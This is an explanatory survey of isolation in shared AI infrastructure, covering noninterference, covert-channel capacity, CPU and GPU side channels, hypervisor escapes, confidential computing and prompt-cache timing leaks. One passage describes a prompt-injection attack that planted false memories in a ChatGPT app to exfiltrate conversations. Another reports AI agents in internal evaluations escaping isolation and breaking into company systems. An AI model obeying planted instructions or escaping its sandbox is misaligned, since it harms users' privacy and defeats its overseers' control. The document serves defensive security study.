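A more recent defence of monoculture comes from research on fairness. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) compare monoculture, in which every firm in a field uses the same algorithm to make a decision such as whom to hire, with "polyculture", in which each firm uses a different one. They consider three objections to monoculture.

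Hedden and Raghavan reject the most common objection, that one algorithm could shut the same people out of every job. With a fixed number of jobs, the same number of people go without one whether firms share an algorithm or use separate ones, because a firm whose first choice has gone elsewhere hires the next person on its list. In their example, two firms each hire one of three candidates. If all rankings are equally likely, a given candidate is left out a third of the time under either a shared ranking (2 of 6 cases) or separate ones (12 of 36). Groups may fare better or worse under a shared algorithm, depending on what we assume about its biases.

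The objection about agency has two opposite versions. One is that a single algorithm leaves people too little room to improve their chances, and the other is that it encourages them to game the one test that matters. Hedden and Raghavan find considerations on both sides and no good reason, on grounds of agency, to prefer polyculture.

Hedden and Raghavan take the objection about information more seriously. Several algorithms with independent errors can together pick better candidates than one algorithm of the same quality. Using several also allows more exploration. If a good option does badly early on by chance, people who share one record may all give up on it, while some separate groups may keep trying it. Hedden and Raghavan prove, for a simple model, that over a long enough period a shared record fails to identify the best option more often than separate records do. They propose combining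 the many algorithms into one "ensemble", which selected better candidates than polyculture did in their hiring simulations. They leave open whether anyone could build such an ensemble in practice, and leave fields such as medicine and criminal justice to later work.

Most of this does not carry over to security, which Hedden and Raghavan mention only as an analogy, in a footnote citing Birman and Schneider. Their reply on exclusion depends on a fixed number of jobs, but there is no fixed number of break-ins. An email whose hidden instructions deceive the model at one company is no less likely to deceive the same model at the next. Hedden and Raghavan accept that the result changes when places are unlimited. If every firm hired anyone above a set score, an applicant would have a better chance of at least one offer under polyculture. An attacker is in the same position as that applicant, with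 more chances to get in somewhere if the companies use different models, and a chance of getting in everywhere or nowhere if they share one. As in the office with five computers, which arrangement is worse depends on how much harm the attacker can do from a single entry.

The simulations also treat an algorithm's errors as random noise, but an attacker searches for inputs the model gets wrong and reuses them. Hedden and Raghavan come closest to this situation when they discuss gaming. They suggest that an ensemble could discourage it if real improvement raised a candidate's average score more than tricks did. That may work on job applicants, who can choose to become better qualified. An attacker has no honest alternative, so an ensemble would have to make the tricks themselves fail.

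One of their smaller points does apply to security. They note that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when all outcomes come directly from one algorithm than when many algorithms interact. An attack may likewise be easier to trace, and a provider that traces one to a flaw in its hosted model can work on a fix for all its customers at once.

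## The case for sharing behind enforced boundaries

Repairing a shared model for every customer at once does not stop those customers from learning about each other through the provider's machines. Someone who favours boundaries would keep the shared machines but ask for a guarantee that each customer sees exactly what it would see if it were alone, or that any information passing between customers stays below a stated limit. Even NIST's entry on minimized sharing, as myctrl.tools reproduces it, allows this. It suggests making a common mechanism reentrant, so that it keeps no changeable data of its own, or virtualized, so that each user appears to have a separate one.

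### One machine that behaves like several

*Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) started from a practical problem with the security kernels of the time. In military systems, the kernel enforced one rule everywhere, that information could flow to a higher security level but never to a lower one. A program that printed everybody's files could not work under that rule. It had to run at the highest level to read all the files, so when it deleted a low-level file after printing it, the kernel treated the deletion as a forbidden downward flow. Designers therefore exempted the printing program, along with backup programs and some network software. Verifying the system then meant verifying all the exempt programs as well as the kernel, but nobody had clearly stated what to prove about them.

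Rushby proposed that designers first imagine a system in which each user has a separate computer and a private line to a common file server. Only the file server has to enforce the rule about security levels, because the users have no other way to reach each other. A print server would have its own requirements, such as never printing part of one job inside another. A *separation kernel* then runs all these imaginary computers on one real processor, so that the programs cannot tell the difference. The kernel contains no rules about security levels.

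A virtual machine monitor, now usually called a hypervisor, is similar to a separation kernel. It gives each user a simulated copy of the hardware that can run a whole operating system. A separation kernel does not have to imitate the hardware exactly, but it must provide communication lines between certain compartments and ensure there are no others. The usual definition of a virtual machine monitor also makes an exception for timing, since programs sharing a processor slow each other down.

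British defence researchers had already built a separation kernel for a small computer, the PDP-11/34. It used about 5,000 words of memory, including its data. Each program had a fixed area of memory and its own devices, and ran until it handed control to the next program, so the kernel needed no scheduler. This works for a few fixed programs with a common purpose. But a provider whose customers come and go can't give each one a permanent share of memory or rely on their programs to give up the processor.

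The intended use was equipment such as a box that encrypts messages before they enter a network. One compartment receives readable messages and sends them through an encryption unit to a second compartment, which transmits them. The headers have to bypass the encryption unit because the network needs to read them. The software in the first compartment is too large to verify, and it might send readable messages through the bypass too. Rushby therefore put a small program called a censor on the bypass to check that the traffic looks like genuine headers. The first compartment could still leak some information through its choice of headers, but much more slowly.

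To prove that a kernel contains no unofficial channels, Rushby suggested cutting the official ones. If programs A and B communicate through a shared variable X, the verifier renames it X1 wherever A uses it and X2 wherever B does. If A and B are then completely isolated, it should follow that X was their only channel. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, acknowledged that this argument was subtly flawed, although his method for proving complete isolation still held with minor corrections.

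### What another user can observe

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined what a boundary should achieve without saying how to build it. One group of users is *noninterfering* with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see. Let w be any sequence of commands from all the users, and let w′ be the same sequence after deleting every command from group G. Group G does not interfere with user u if

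out(w, u) = out(w′, u) for every possible w,

where out(w, u) is what u sees after the sequence w. In a military system, G would be the high-level users and u any low-level user. If the condition holds in both directions between every pair of users, they are completely isolated, which is what Rushby wanted to prove about a separation kernel once he had cut the official channels.

Nobody can test every sequence of commands, so verifiers prove conditions on single commands. A high user's command must leave the low user's view of the system unchanged. If two states look the same to the low user, the system must give that user the same replies in both, and running any command in both must lead to states that still look the same to that user.

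Suppose Harriet can read secret files and Leo cannot, but both have permission to read a public library file. Harriet reads page 7 of the library file, which loads it into memory. Leo then requests the same page and gets it in 1 millisecond. Without Harriet's command, the system would have to fetch the page from disk, which takes, say, 30 milliseconds. Leo receives the same text in both cases, and neither of them has read anything without permission. But if Leo can time his request, Harriet has interfered with him, because her command changed the delay he measures.

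Goguen and Meseguer assume that their output function includes all the information the system gives a user. A proof of noninterference therefore doesn't cover delays unless the model includes them. Rushby sets out conditions under which access control guarantees noninterference. One of them is that a reply depends only on data the user has permission to observe. Leo's delay depends on which pages are in memory, and no file permission covers that.

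A program running in Harriet's name could use this difference to send Leo a message. In a 1990 account on the Multics history site Multicians, Tom Van Vleck recalls assuring a colleague in about 1976 that timing channels were too slow and noisy to matter. A few days later, his friend Bob Mullen showed him two programs on an MIT Multics machine under average load. Whatever Van Vleck typed into one program came out of the other a few seconds later, with an occasional X in place of a letter. The programs communicated through the same kind of delay, using the pages of a public library file.

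Van Vleck thought the channel would be difficult to close. The system would have to do extra bookkeeping and read pages from disk that it already had in memory. Closing a similar channel through the processor would require the scheduler to reserve time for high-level programs and leave the processor idle when they did not use it. Time protection, which tries to make a program's speed independent of its neighbours, adds similar overhead. Complete noninterference therefore gives up some of the savings that made sharing attractive.

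The definition is also too strict for some systems. In the encryption box, the first compartment has to affect the second, because the messages come from the first. Rushby therefore uses Haigh and Young's version of the definition, which keeps a command in the sequence if a permitted intermediary, such as the encryption unit, acts after it.

### Measuring a leak

If a channel is impractical to close, a designer can try to limit how much information it carries. The standard measure is *capacity*, the highest rate at which a sender and receiver can communicate with an error rate as low as they like. Capacity equals the maximum mutual information between the sent and received signals, which is how much the received signal reduces uncertainty about the sent one.

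Suppose a channel like Mullen's has two signals, fast and slow, and the receiver misreads each of them 10% of the time. The receiver doesn't know which readings are wrong, so each one is worth considerably less than 0.9 bits. For an error rate p, the capacity is 1 − H(p), where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H(0.1) is about 0.47, which leaves 0.53 bits per probe. With 10 probes a second, the pair can send 5.3 bits a second, so sending a 128-bit encryption key takes about 24 seconds. Other error rates give the following times.

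| Probes misread | Capacity per probe | Time for a 128-bit key at 10 probes a second |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 13 seconds |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 24 seconds |
| 25% | 0.19 bits | 68 seconds |
| 40% | 0.029 bits | 7 minutes |
| 45% | 0.0072 bits | 30 minutes |
| 50% | 0 | Never |

Mullen told Van Vleck that noise was irrelevant to the bandwidth. He exaggerated, but noise is a weak defence until the receiver can do little better than guess.

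These times assume a cooperating sender and ideal coding. If the sender instead repeated each bit three times and the receiver took the majority, sending the key would take 38 seconds, and about four of its 128 bits would still be wrong. In a side channel, nobody encodes the key for the attacker, and the victim's delays may depend only slightly on the key or reveal the same few bits repeatedly. The 24-second figure therefore does not predict how long a side-channel attack would take.

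Gray's *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel* describes a much faster covert channel. Several processors share a bus, the connection through which they reach memory. Each millisecond, the sender either floods the bus with requests or makes none, and the receiver notes whether its own requests slow down. The channel can carry 1,000 bits a second even when access controls prevent the receiver from reading any of the sender's data.

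Wei-Ming Hu of Digital Equipment Corporation tried to limit such channels with *fuzzy time*, which makes every clock available to a program inaccurate. On the company's VAX security kernel, clock ticks came at random intervals that averaged 20 milliseconds, so the receiver got about 50 signals a second instead of 1,000. Hu reported that the bus channel then carried fewer than 10 bits a second. In benchmarks, fuzzy time used 5 to 6% of the processor's capacity.

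Hu's team obtained that figure by writing a sender and a receiver and measuring how fast they communicated. Gray points out that this gives only a lower bound on the capacity, because a better-designed pair might communicate faster. Neither he nor Hu could calculate the actual capacity. Gray's proposal leaves the clocks accurate. Every 10 milliseconds, a random bit sets the bus to a secure or an insecure mode, and the designer chooses how often each occurs. More time in the secure mode reduces both the leak and the machine's performance, and the scheme is simple enough for the designer to calculate the trade-off in advance.

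### Which boundary for which shared part

A provider can separate cache entries much as Rushby renamed X. If an entry's name depends only on the text, two customers who send the same text will find the same entry. Making the name depend on the customer too, as in cache salting, ensures that each customer finds only its own entries. This doesn't block anything the customers meant to exchange. But their entries still compete for space, so one customer's heavy use can push out another's entries and slow its replies.

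Separate names would defeat the purpose of a memory store, which exists so that some people can read what others have written. Each record needs an owner and a list of permitted readers, and ordinary code should check them whenever anyone reads or changes the record. As with any access control, a permitted reader can still pass the record on, and the time a search takes may reveal something about records the user is not allowed to see.

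Trained weights contain no separate entries to rename or records to check, because each contributor's data may have influenced many of the same numbers. Strict noninterference would also be useless here. It would require the model to give exactly the same answers if the developer retrained it without one contributor's documents, so the model could not learn anything from them. The developer can instead require that removing those documents change the probability of any answer only slightly. Differential privacy makes this requirement precise. The model can then learn what many contributors have in common while revealing little about whether any one of them took part.

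### When the boundary is the model's own judgement

Some applications put several parties' information into one context and instruct the model to keep it apart. Noninterference would require the reply to one party to stay the same if the other parties' information were deleted from the context. But the model computes its reply from the whole context, including any information it was told to ignore. That information can affect the wording of the reply even if the model never mentions it.

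*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component, as an operating system treats a user's program, and enforce rules in code outside it. One of the eleven real attacks it discusses involved the "Memories" feature of the ChatGPT app for Mac computers. Hidden instructions in a document or website got into the user's stored memories and made the app send all the user's later conversations to the attacker. The app sent each conversation by requesting an invisible image whose web address contained the text. A simple ownership check would probably have allowed the false memory, because the app was writing to the user's own store. The app also needed a rule about where the text had come from and a limit on which servers it could contact.

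The paper conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past a model's own separation of instructions from data. Models may turn out to do better than that, but testing alone cannot settle the question, for the same reason that Hu's measurements could not. If a model resists 10,000 test attacks, that result still puts no upper limit on what a better attacker could get out of it. A more robust model does leave fewer attacks for the code outside it to stop.

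That code can fail too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents, running in internal evaluations with reduced safeguards, bypassed their isolation through shared infrastructure. They broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

A censor can at least limit how much information a reply carries, however the model behaves. If the application accepts only one of 16 categories as a reply, the choice of category can carry at most 4 bits. A reply of 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 65,536 can carry up to 3,200 bits, enough for 25 keys of 128 bits each. An application that needs the model to write freely has to rely much more on keeping other customers' records out of the context.

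## Whether isolation holds on shared processors and hypervisors

Keeping other customers' records out of a model's context protects those records only if the computers running the model also keep customers apart. Cloud providers rent out virtual machines on shared servers, and the hypervisor restricts each one to its own memory. But the virtual machines still share the processor, including its caches and the circuits that predict what a program will do next.

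### What a shared cache reveals

A processor takes about a nanosecond to read data from its nearest cache and perhaps a hundred times as long to read it from main memory. The cache stores data in blocks called lines, typically of 64 bytes, and a line's address determines which small group of slots, or set, it can occupy. Suppose a spy program fills one set with its own lines, lets another program run briefly, and then times reading its lines back. If one of them is slow to read, the other program has probably used an address that belongs to the same set and pushed that line out. The spy program can therefore find out roughly which addresses the other program used without reading any of its memory.

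This is dangerous if the address depends on a secret. Many older programs for AES, the standard encryption method, look up values in tables of 256 four-byte entries. Such a table fills 16 cache lines, so a spy who sees which line the program used learns four of the eight bits that selected the entry. In the first round of AES, those eight bits combine one byte of the message with one byte of the key, so a spy who also knows the message learns half of that key byte. Careful programmers now write encryption code whose memory accesses don't depend on the key, but few would write a whole web server that way.

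### Why correct checks did not help

Main memory is slow, so modern processors use speculative execution to avoid waiting for it. They predict which way a program will go, run the next instructions in advance, and undo them if the prediction was wrong. Suppose a program checks that a requested position is between one and ten before reading from a list of ten numbers. After thousands of valid requests, the processor predicts that the next one will be valid too. If that request is for position 5,000, the processor may briefly read whatever is stored there, such as part of a password, before it finds that the check has failed.

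The processor then discards the result, but the data it loaded stays in the cache. If one of the discarded instructions used the password to choose which address to load, someone who times the cache can work out part of the password. Researchers named this flaw Spectre and disclosed it in January 2018 together with Meltdown. Meltdown, which affected mostly Intel processors, let an ordinary program briefly use data from the operating system's memory before the processor blocked the access.

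L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF), from the same month, affected virtual machines more directly. A page table translates a program's addresses into physical ones. Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues explain in *Rain* that when an affected Intel processor reaches an invalid entry in this table, it abandons the translation but still looks for the entry's address in the L1 cache, its smallest and fastest cache. Each virtual machine, or guest, writes its own page tables, so it could enter any physical address on the server and briefly use the data there if a copy was in the L1 cache.

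In all three cases, the software had set its boundaries correctly. The processors also met their specifications, which describe what registers and memory contain after each instruction but not what the cache contains. Neither seL4's proof, which relied on assumptions about the hardware, nor a proof of noninterference that left out timing could have ruled out these flaws.

### Attacks on commercial clouds

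To spy on a particular cloud customer in this way, an attacker first needs a virtual machine on the same physical server. Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues (2009), in *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud*, tested how hard that was to get on Amazon's EC2. They rented 20 virtual machines for each of 15 combinations of machine type and data-centre zone, and found that internal network addresses followed a pattern based on type and zone. An attacker could therefore infer a web server's probable type and zone from its address, then keep renting machines of that type in that zone until one was placed on the same physical server.

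In some realistic scenarios, an attacker who spent a few dollars had a 40% chance of placing a virtual machine on the same physical server as the target. If attempts are independent, three give a 78% chance that at least one succeeds. Extracting secrets was harder. Ristenpart and colleagues could measure how heavily a neighbour used the cache and when its activity spiked, which might reveal the timing of keystrokes, but they called these results preliminary. They recommended that providers give customers some control over where their machines run.

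Sixteen years later, Hertogh and colleagues stole a key despite the defenses that providers had adopted against the L1TF processor vulnerability. Providers emptied the L1 cache before running a guest and reserved each processor core for one customer at a time. The reservation was necessary because simultaneous multithreading (SMT) lets a core run two threads at once with the same L1 cache. These measures keep one customer's data out of the cache while another customer is running, but they don't cover data that the hypervisor loads while serving the attacker.

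Hertogh and colleagues found code in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, that speculatively read from an address a guest could influence. The code did nothing further with the value, so it was harmless by itself, but it left the value in the cache, where an L1TF attack could read it. The researchers called the combined attack L1TF Reloaded. Google had tried to remove all such code from KVM in 2020 but missed this instance.

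They tested it on servers they rented from Google and Amazon through ordinary accounts, with the companies' permission, and attacked only their own virtual machines. On Google's N1 machines, the attack recovered a web server's private key in 25 of 28 runs, and the successful runs took 14.2 hours on average. Most of that time was spent on a preliminary search, which could last anywhere from half an hour to three days. On a server with heavy background work, all 10 runs succeeded, taking about 15 hours on average.

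The attack read about one byte a second. On Google's machines, a defence that Google has not described made about half of those bytes wrong. The attacker could still recover the key, which consists of two prime numbers, because a misread number is almost never prime and so the attacker can detect the error. The noise slowed the leak but did not stop it, as with Mullen's channel on Multics.

On Amazon's machines, the same attack obtained only non-sensitive data about the host. Amazon's hypervisor does not keep its guests' memory in its own address space, so the attack could not make the processor load it. Schroeder had recommended the same kind of limit for Multics.

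The study did not test whether an attacker could get onto the same hardware as a chosen victim. The attack works only on older chips, and the researchers counted 4 of Amazon's 10 Intel-based machine types and 4 of Google's 20 that might run on these chips. Linux developers, Google and Amazon have since fixed the vulnerable code, and Google added a defence that hides sensitive memory from the hypervisor most of the time.

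VMScape, an attack that researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in September 2025, also affected current chips. On AMD's Zen processors, the circuit that predicts a program's next steps did not distinguish between the host and its guests, so a guest could train it to mispredict when the host ran. The attack targeted QEMU, which imitates devices such as disks for a KVM guest. According to the abstract in Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre Branch Target Injection, Spectre-BTI, Attack Primitives On CPUs*, the attack read 32 bytes a second on a Zen 4 processor. Linux Journal's *VMScape* puts the time to extract a disk-encryption key at about 1,000 seconds.

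KVM normally runs a separate QEMU process for each guest, so this attack exposes the host's secrets more readily than a neighbour's memory. The remedy in the Linux kernel documentation is to clear the predictor after a guest runs and before QEMU does. Xen, another hypervisor, was not affected. Solar Designer (2025), in a post to a security mailing list, quoted an explanation that Xen rarely runs the device software on the same core as the guest, and that its managing virtual machine cannot freely read the host's memory.

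### What 2026 has added

Cloudflare, which runs customers' code close to their users, isolates that code less strongly than a hypervisor does. Its Workers service runs programs from many customers inside one operating-system process and relies on the JavaScript engine to keep them apart. After researchers leaked data at 120 bits an hour in a 2021 study, the company began moving suspicious-looking programs into their own processes. In *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers*, Schwarzl and Pedersen describe a new test on the production service with newer techniques.

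A test program on Cloudflare Workers read a login token from another test program at up to 12 bits a second, 360 times the 2021 rate, according to SC Media's *Researchers demonstrate faster remote Spectre attack against Cloudflare Workers*. Cloudflare had isolated programs it considered suspicious, but the attack avoided detection for long enough to work. Cloudflare then improved its detection and added hardware-enforced memory protection within each process.

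VUSec's *Training Solo* reported two Intel hardware flaws that again allowed Spectre attacks between virtual machines, and demonstrated leaks of operating-system memory at up to 17 kilobytes a second. TONTOU, an attack from MIT in August 2026, went from a program to its own operating system and did not cross between virtual machines. It exploits the brief interval between clearing the predictor and using it. Digital Trends' *MIT researchers found a new Spectre attack* says it read about five bytes a second and obtained a Linux password file in 5 of 10 attempts.

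In November 2026, Google announced defences against three flaws in AMD's Turin processors. AMD had previously said that this generation was not vulnerable to two of them, as The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) reports. Google could protect all its customers against attacks between virtual machines without their help. To protect against attacks within a virtual machine, each customer has to install a patch and then stop and restart the machine. This fits the case for one well-maintained shared mechanism, but it also shows how much whoever maintains it depends on what the chip maker knows about its own product.

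### Escapes from the hypervisor

A hypervisor escape starts from an ordinary software bug. A guest sends the hypervisor malformed input, the hypervisor mishandles it, and the guest's owner gains control of the host. Side channels need no mistake in the hypervisor's logic, but they only let the attacker read data, not change it.

In 2015, Jason Geffner of the security company CrowdStrike found VENOM, a bug in the QEMU code that emulates a floppy disk drive. The bug dated from 2004, and many systems kept the code active even if nobody had set up a floppy drive. *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026) lists similar bugs in QEMU's emulation of a graphics card and a network card, and rates escapes as the most severe threat to multi-tenant clouds.

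CrowdStrike knew of no attacks that used VENOM. Attackers did use three flaws in VMware's hypervisors, which Broadcom, VMware's owner, patched in March 2025. Together, the flaws let someone with administrator rights inside a virtual machine take over the host. In January 2026, the security company Huntress described a break-in from December 2025 in which the intruders brought a ready-made toolkit for escaping VMware virtual machines. Based on traces in the files, Huntress judged that the toolkit's developers may have been working on it in February 2024, a year before the patches.

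Side channels are better suited to stealing small secrets than to copying an AI model's weights, because they leak data slowly. The 70-billion-parameter model from the discussion of costs has 140 GB of weights. At one byte a second, L1TF Reloaded would need more than 4,000 years to copy them. VMScape would need about 140 years, and even a leak of 17 kilobytes a second would take three months. An intruder who controls the host could send the weights over a 10-gigabit network connection in about two minutes. A side channel might still leak a key that opens the storage where the weights are.

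Escapes and side channels sometimes exploit the same design choice. *Breaking Isolation* (2025) points out that most hypervisors prevent guests from reading the host's memory but let the host read guests' memory freely. An attacker who has found a bug can prepare data in the guest's own memory for the host to use. L1TF Reloaded, a side-channel attack, relied on the host's access to read a victim's memory. A hypervisor with less access to its guests would make both attacks harder.

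### GPUs and the machines around them

Large models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have weaknesses of their own. All the attacks described so far require running a program on the provider's processors, which a customer who only sends prompts to a hosted model cannot do. The attacks matter more to companies that rent a GPU for their own code. They also matter to customers of AI agents that write and run programs, because the provider may run one customer's programs on the same server as another's.

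A GPU gives each program a small, fast working area called local memory. LeftoverLocals, published in January 2024 by Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits, showed that some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination did not clear this memory before the next program began. On one AMD card, a second program could collect about 181 MB of leftover data for each question a user asked a 7-billion-parameter model, enough to reconstruct the model's answer. The attacker only had to run a program on the same GPU and did not need to measure timing. Nvidia's GPUs did not show the flaw.

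GPUHammer, an attack that Lin, Qu and Saileshwar of the University of Toronto published in 2025, corrupts data by repeatedly reading certain rows of a memory chip. Enough reads can disturb the electric charge in neighbouring rows and flip a bit from 0 to 1 or back. The researchers produced eight such flips on an Nvidia A6000. In one test, a single flip in a model's weights cut its accuracy at recognising images from 80% to 0.1%. Everyone using that copy of the model would have received the bad answers, so one tenant's interference would have caused a common failure. The researchers found no flips on an Nvidia A100, which uses a different kind of memory.

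Many GPU services run customers' programs in containers, which package a program with its files but use the host's operating system. In July 2025, the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in the Nvidia Container Toolkit, the software that gives containers access to GPUs. A malicious container could exploit the flaw to take over the host. Giving each customer a separate GPU would prevent the first two attacks in this table, but not an escape from the container.

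| Weakness | What the attacker must share with the victim | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| LeftoverLocals | The same GPU | Read data left in local memory |
| GPUHammer | The same GPU memory | Corrupt a model's weights |
| Nvidia Container Toolkit flaw | The same host, even with separate GPUs | Control the host |
| L1TF Reloaded | The same server, but not the same core | Read the victim's memory slowly |
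| Attack on Cloudflare Workers | The same operating-system process | Read the victim's memory slowly |
| VENOM and the VMware flaws | The same server | Control the host |

### What the defences cost

Emptying the L1 cache and reserving each core for one customer is popular because it slows machines relatively little. Hertogh and colleagues calculate that emptying the cache every time and also turning off SMT would leave an L1TF attacker able to read only its own data. But when Intel introduced SMT on server chips, Marr, Binns and colleagues (2002) measured gains of up to 30% on common server tasks, so turning it off would reduce such a server's output by up to 23%.

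A more thorough approach is to run the hypervisor and its guests on separate cores, so that an attacker never shares a core with code that can reach other guests' memory. A prototype of this design stopped 24 of the 27 speculative attacks then known on Intel processors, and made basic operating-system tasks take 11.2% longer. Hertogh and colleagues note that nobody has reported how the design performs when the hypervisor runs several virtual machines, the case that matters to cloud providers.

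Ge, Yarom and colleagues (2019), in *Time Protection*, built a defence against cache timing into seL4. The kernel divides the larger caches by giving each group of programs memory that maps to different cache sets. It empties the small caches whenever it switches between groups, and makes every switch take the same time, because the time needed to empty a cache could reveal what a program had done. Each group also gets its own copy of most of the kernel, which is a very literal application of least common mechanism. The average slowdown on their benchmarks was a few percent. The design cannot stop programs on different cores from signalling through the connection to memory, because current processors give the kernel no way to divide it.

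Customers can also rent a whole server. Google charges 10% more for the processors and memory, and the customer pays for the entire machine, so a customer who needs only half of it pays 2.2 times as much as on a shared server. Renting the whole server prevents most of the attacks in the table because no other customers use it, but the customer still depends on the provider's hypervisor.

Confidential computing is meant to make customers less dependent on the hypervisor. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never gets, and gives the customer a signed report of which software is running. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured an overhead below 7% for most typical queries to language models, and almost none for large models with long inputs. The overhead is low because calculations on the GPU run at nearly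 full speed, and most of the extra work comes from moving encrypted data between the main processor and the GPU.

Recent attacks have defeated this protection. Battering RAM, from October 2025, used a device costing about $50, placed between the processor and its memory, to redirect protected data. TEE.fail, from the same month, did something similar on newer memory with equipment costing less than $1,000, and obtained keys that sign the reports. Anyone with those keys can fake a report, including for Nvidia's GPUs. Both attacks require physical access to the server, which Intel and AMD exclude from the threats they promise to stop.

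Other attacks need only control of the host's software. In *StackWarp*, Theobald (2026) describes one that can manipulate data in AMD's confidential virtual machines, and says AMD has released updates. In *TDXRay* (2026), Intel responds to a claim that a malicious host can infer data from Intel's confidential virtual machines by watching memory accesses. Intel says customers can prevent this by following its advice on writing software, but programmers would then have to make their memory accesses independent of secrets. In November 2026, The Hacker News' *Side-Channel Attack* page listed two more attacks on AMD's system, Mior and Skyfall. Mior can also fake the signed report.

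Another tenant would have to escape from its own virtual machine before using most of these methods. Confidential computing is therefore still a useful second barrier between tenants, even though it has not protected them from the provider as fully as promised.

| Defence | Measured cost or price | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Turning off SMT | Up to 23% of output on server tasks | Attacks through other shared parts |
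| Separate cores for the hypervisor | 11.2% on basic operating-system tasks | Unknown cost with several guests |
| Time protection in seL4 | A few percent on average | Signals through the memory connection |
| Dedicated host | 10% premium, plus any unused capacity | Flaws in the hypervisor |
| Confidential computing on Nvidia GPUs | Under 7% for most typical queries | Physical attacks and a malicious host |
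| Error-correcting GPU memory, against GPUHammer | Up to 10% of speed and 6.25% of memory | Several flips close together |

### What attackers have used

Hertogh and colleagues carried out their speculative attack on a commercial cloud as research, and they knew of no earlier report of a realistic one. Cloudflare said it had found no sign of such attacks on Workers in the previous three years. The US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities includes all three VMware flaws from 2025, but it included none of the three AMD flaws from November 2026 when The Hacker News reported on them.

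This record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Google and Amazon knew that Hertogh and colleagues were attacking their machines over several months, yet their monitoring systems detected nothing. A criminal who used the same method might also go undetected. Such attacks are more likely to be rare because criminals usually have easier options. An attacker would have to get onto the right server and then perhaps wait 14 hours for a key, when a careless employee might already have published that key by mistake.

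Escapes are also uncommon, but investigators have found them in real break-ins. In the case Huntress described, the intruders got into the company's network, probably through a compromised remote-access system, and then attacked the company's own VMware servers, so they did not cross from one cloud customer to another.

Misconfiguration has had many more victims. In 2019, an intruder stole data about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada from the bank Capital One, which stored it on Amazon's cloud. The intruder used a badly configured firewall in the bank's own system, without breaking Amazon's boundaries between customers. Neither a dedicated server nor confidential computing would have stopped the theft, because the storage service treated the intruder's requests as the bank's own.

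## Whether one customer's prompts leak to another through shared inference

A customer who only sends prompts to a hosted model can still time the replies, and a reply may come sooner if the provider has recently processed the same text for another customer. Providers process repeated text faster on purpose, so this leak does not depend on a bug.

### Why repeated text is faster

A model splits a prompt into tokens, turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes three more lists for every token, called a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the model compares the token's query with its own key and the keys of all earlier tokens, then mixes in the values of the tokens whose keys match best. The key and value of the 500th token therefore depend only on the first 500 tokens. If two prompts begin with the same 500 tokens, the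 keys and values for those tokens are the same, whatever follows them.

Computing these lists for the prompt is called prefill. The model can't produce the first token of its reply until prefill is finished, so a long prompt means a long time to first token. If the provider has kept the keys and values from an earlier prompt with the same beginning, or prefix, it can load them and start prefill where the new prompt differs. This is called a cache hit. Only a shared prefix counts, because if two prompts differ in the fifth token, every key and value from there on may differ too, even if the rest of the text is identical.

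The server also needs a quick way to find out how much of a new prompt it already has. vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, divides text into blocks of 16 tokens and names each block with a hash. A hash is a short code computed from some input, and two different inputs practically never give the same code. Each hash includes the one before it:

h₀ = H(block 0), h₁ = H(h₀, block 1), h₂ = H(h₁, block 2), and so on.

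The hash h₂ identifies everything in the prompt up to the end of block 2. The server looks up the hashes in order and stops at the first one it doesn't find. Two prompts that first differ around token 1,990 share 124 blocks, while two that differ at token 5 share none.

Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, measured the effect for a 7-billion-parameter model on an Nvidia A100. With a 2,119-token prefix, the time to first token was 149.6 ms when the prefix was not cached and 32.8 ms when it was. With a 1,447-token prefix, the times were 104.1 and 38.7 ms. Short prompts leak less because a cache hit saves less work. These figures come from the server's counters, so they exclude network delays, which make the difference harder for a customer to detect.

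Some providers make timing unnecessary. Their replies state how many of the prompt's tokens came from the cache, since those tokens cost less.

### What audits of providers have found

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. One account, the victim, sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, which nobody else would have sent. Another account, the attacker, then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending. The researchers compared response times for the attacker's prompts with those for entirely new random prompts.

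If a provider does not reuse text between the two accounts, both sets of response times come from the same distribution. The researchers collected 250 response times for each set and applied the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. They reported caching only if a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 100 million tests. They first ran the test within one account, then between two members of one organisation, and finally between unrelated customers.

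Gu and colleagues found caching at eight providers, and seven of those shared cached text among all their customers. OpenAI was one of the seven because of its embedding model, which converts text into numbers for searching. Its chat model shared text only within an organisation, as did Anthropic's. After they reported the results to the providers, at least five providers made changes, such as ending the sharing between organisations.

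The test can miss a cache. DeepSeek's replies included counts of cached tokens, but the researchers could not detect any difference in speed. So at least one of the nine providers without a positive result did cache prompts. DeepSeek said it kept each user's cache separate, and the token counts were consistent with this.

Later tests suggest that the main providers now separate customers who connect to them directly. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) found no cache sharing between accounts at OpenAI, Groq or Fireworks in November and December 2025. According to provider documentation cited in *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026), by August 2026 OpenAI kept a separate cache for each organisation and Anthropic kept one for each workspace, a subdivision of an organisation. *KeyPooling* also tested three unnamed providers and found that two kept such groups apart. At the third, one team's replies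 showed cached text after another team had sent it, but the paper did not establish why.

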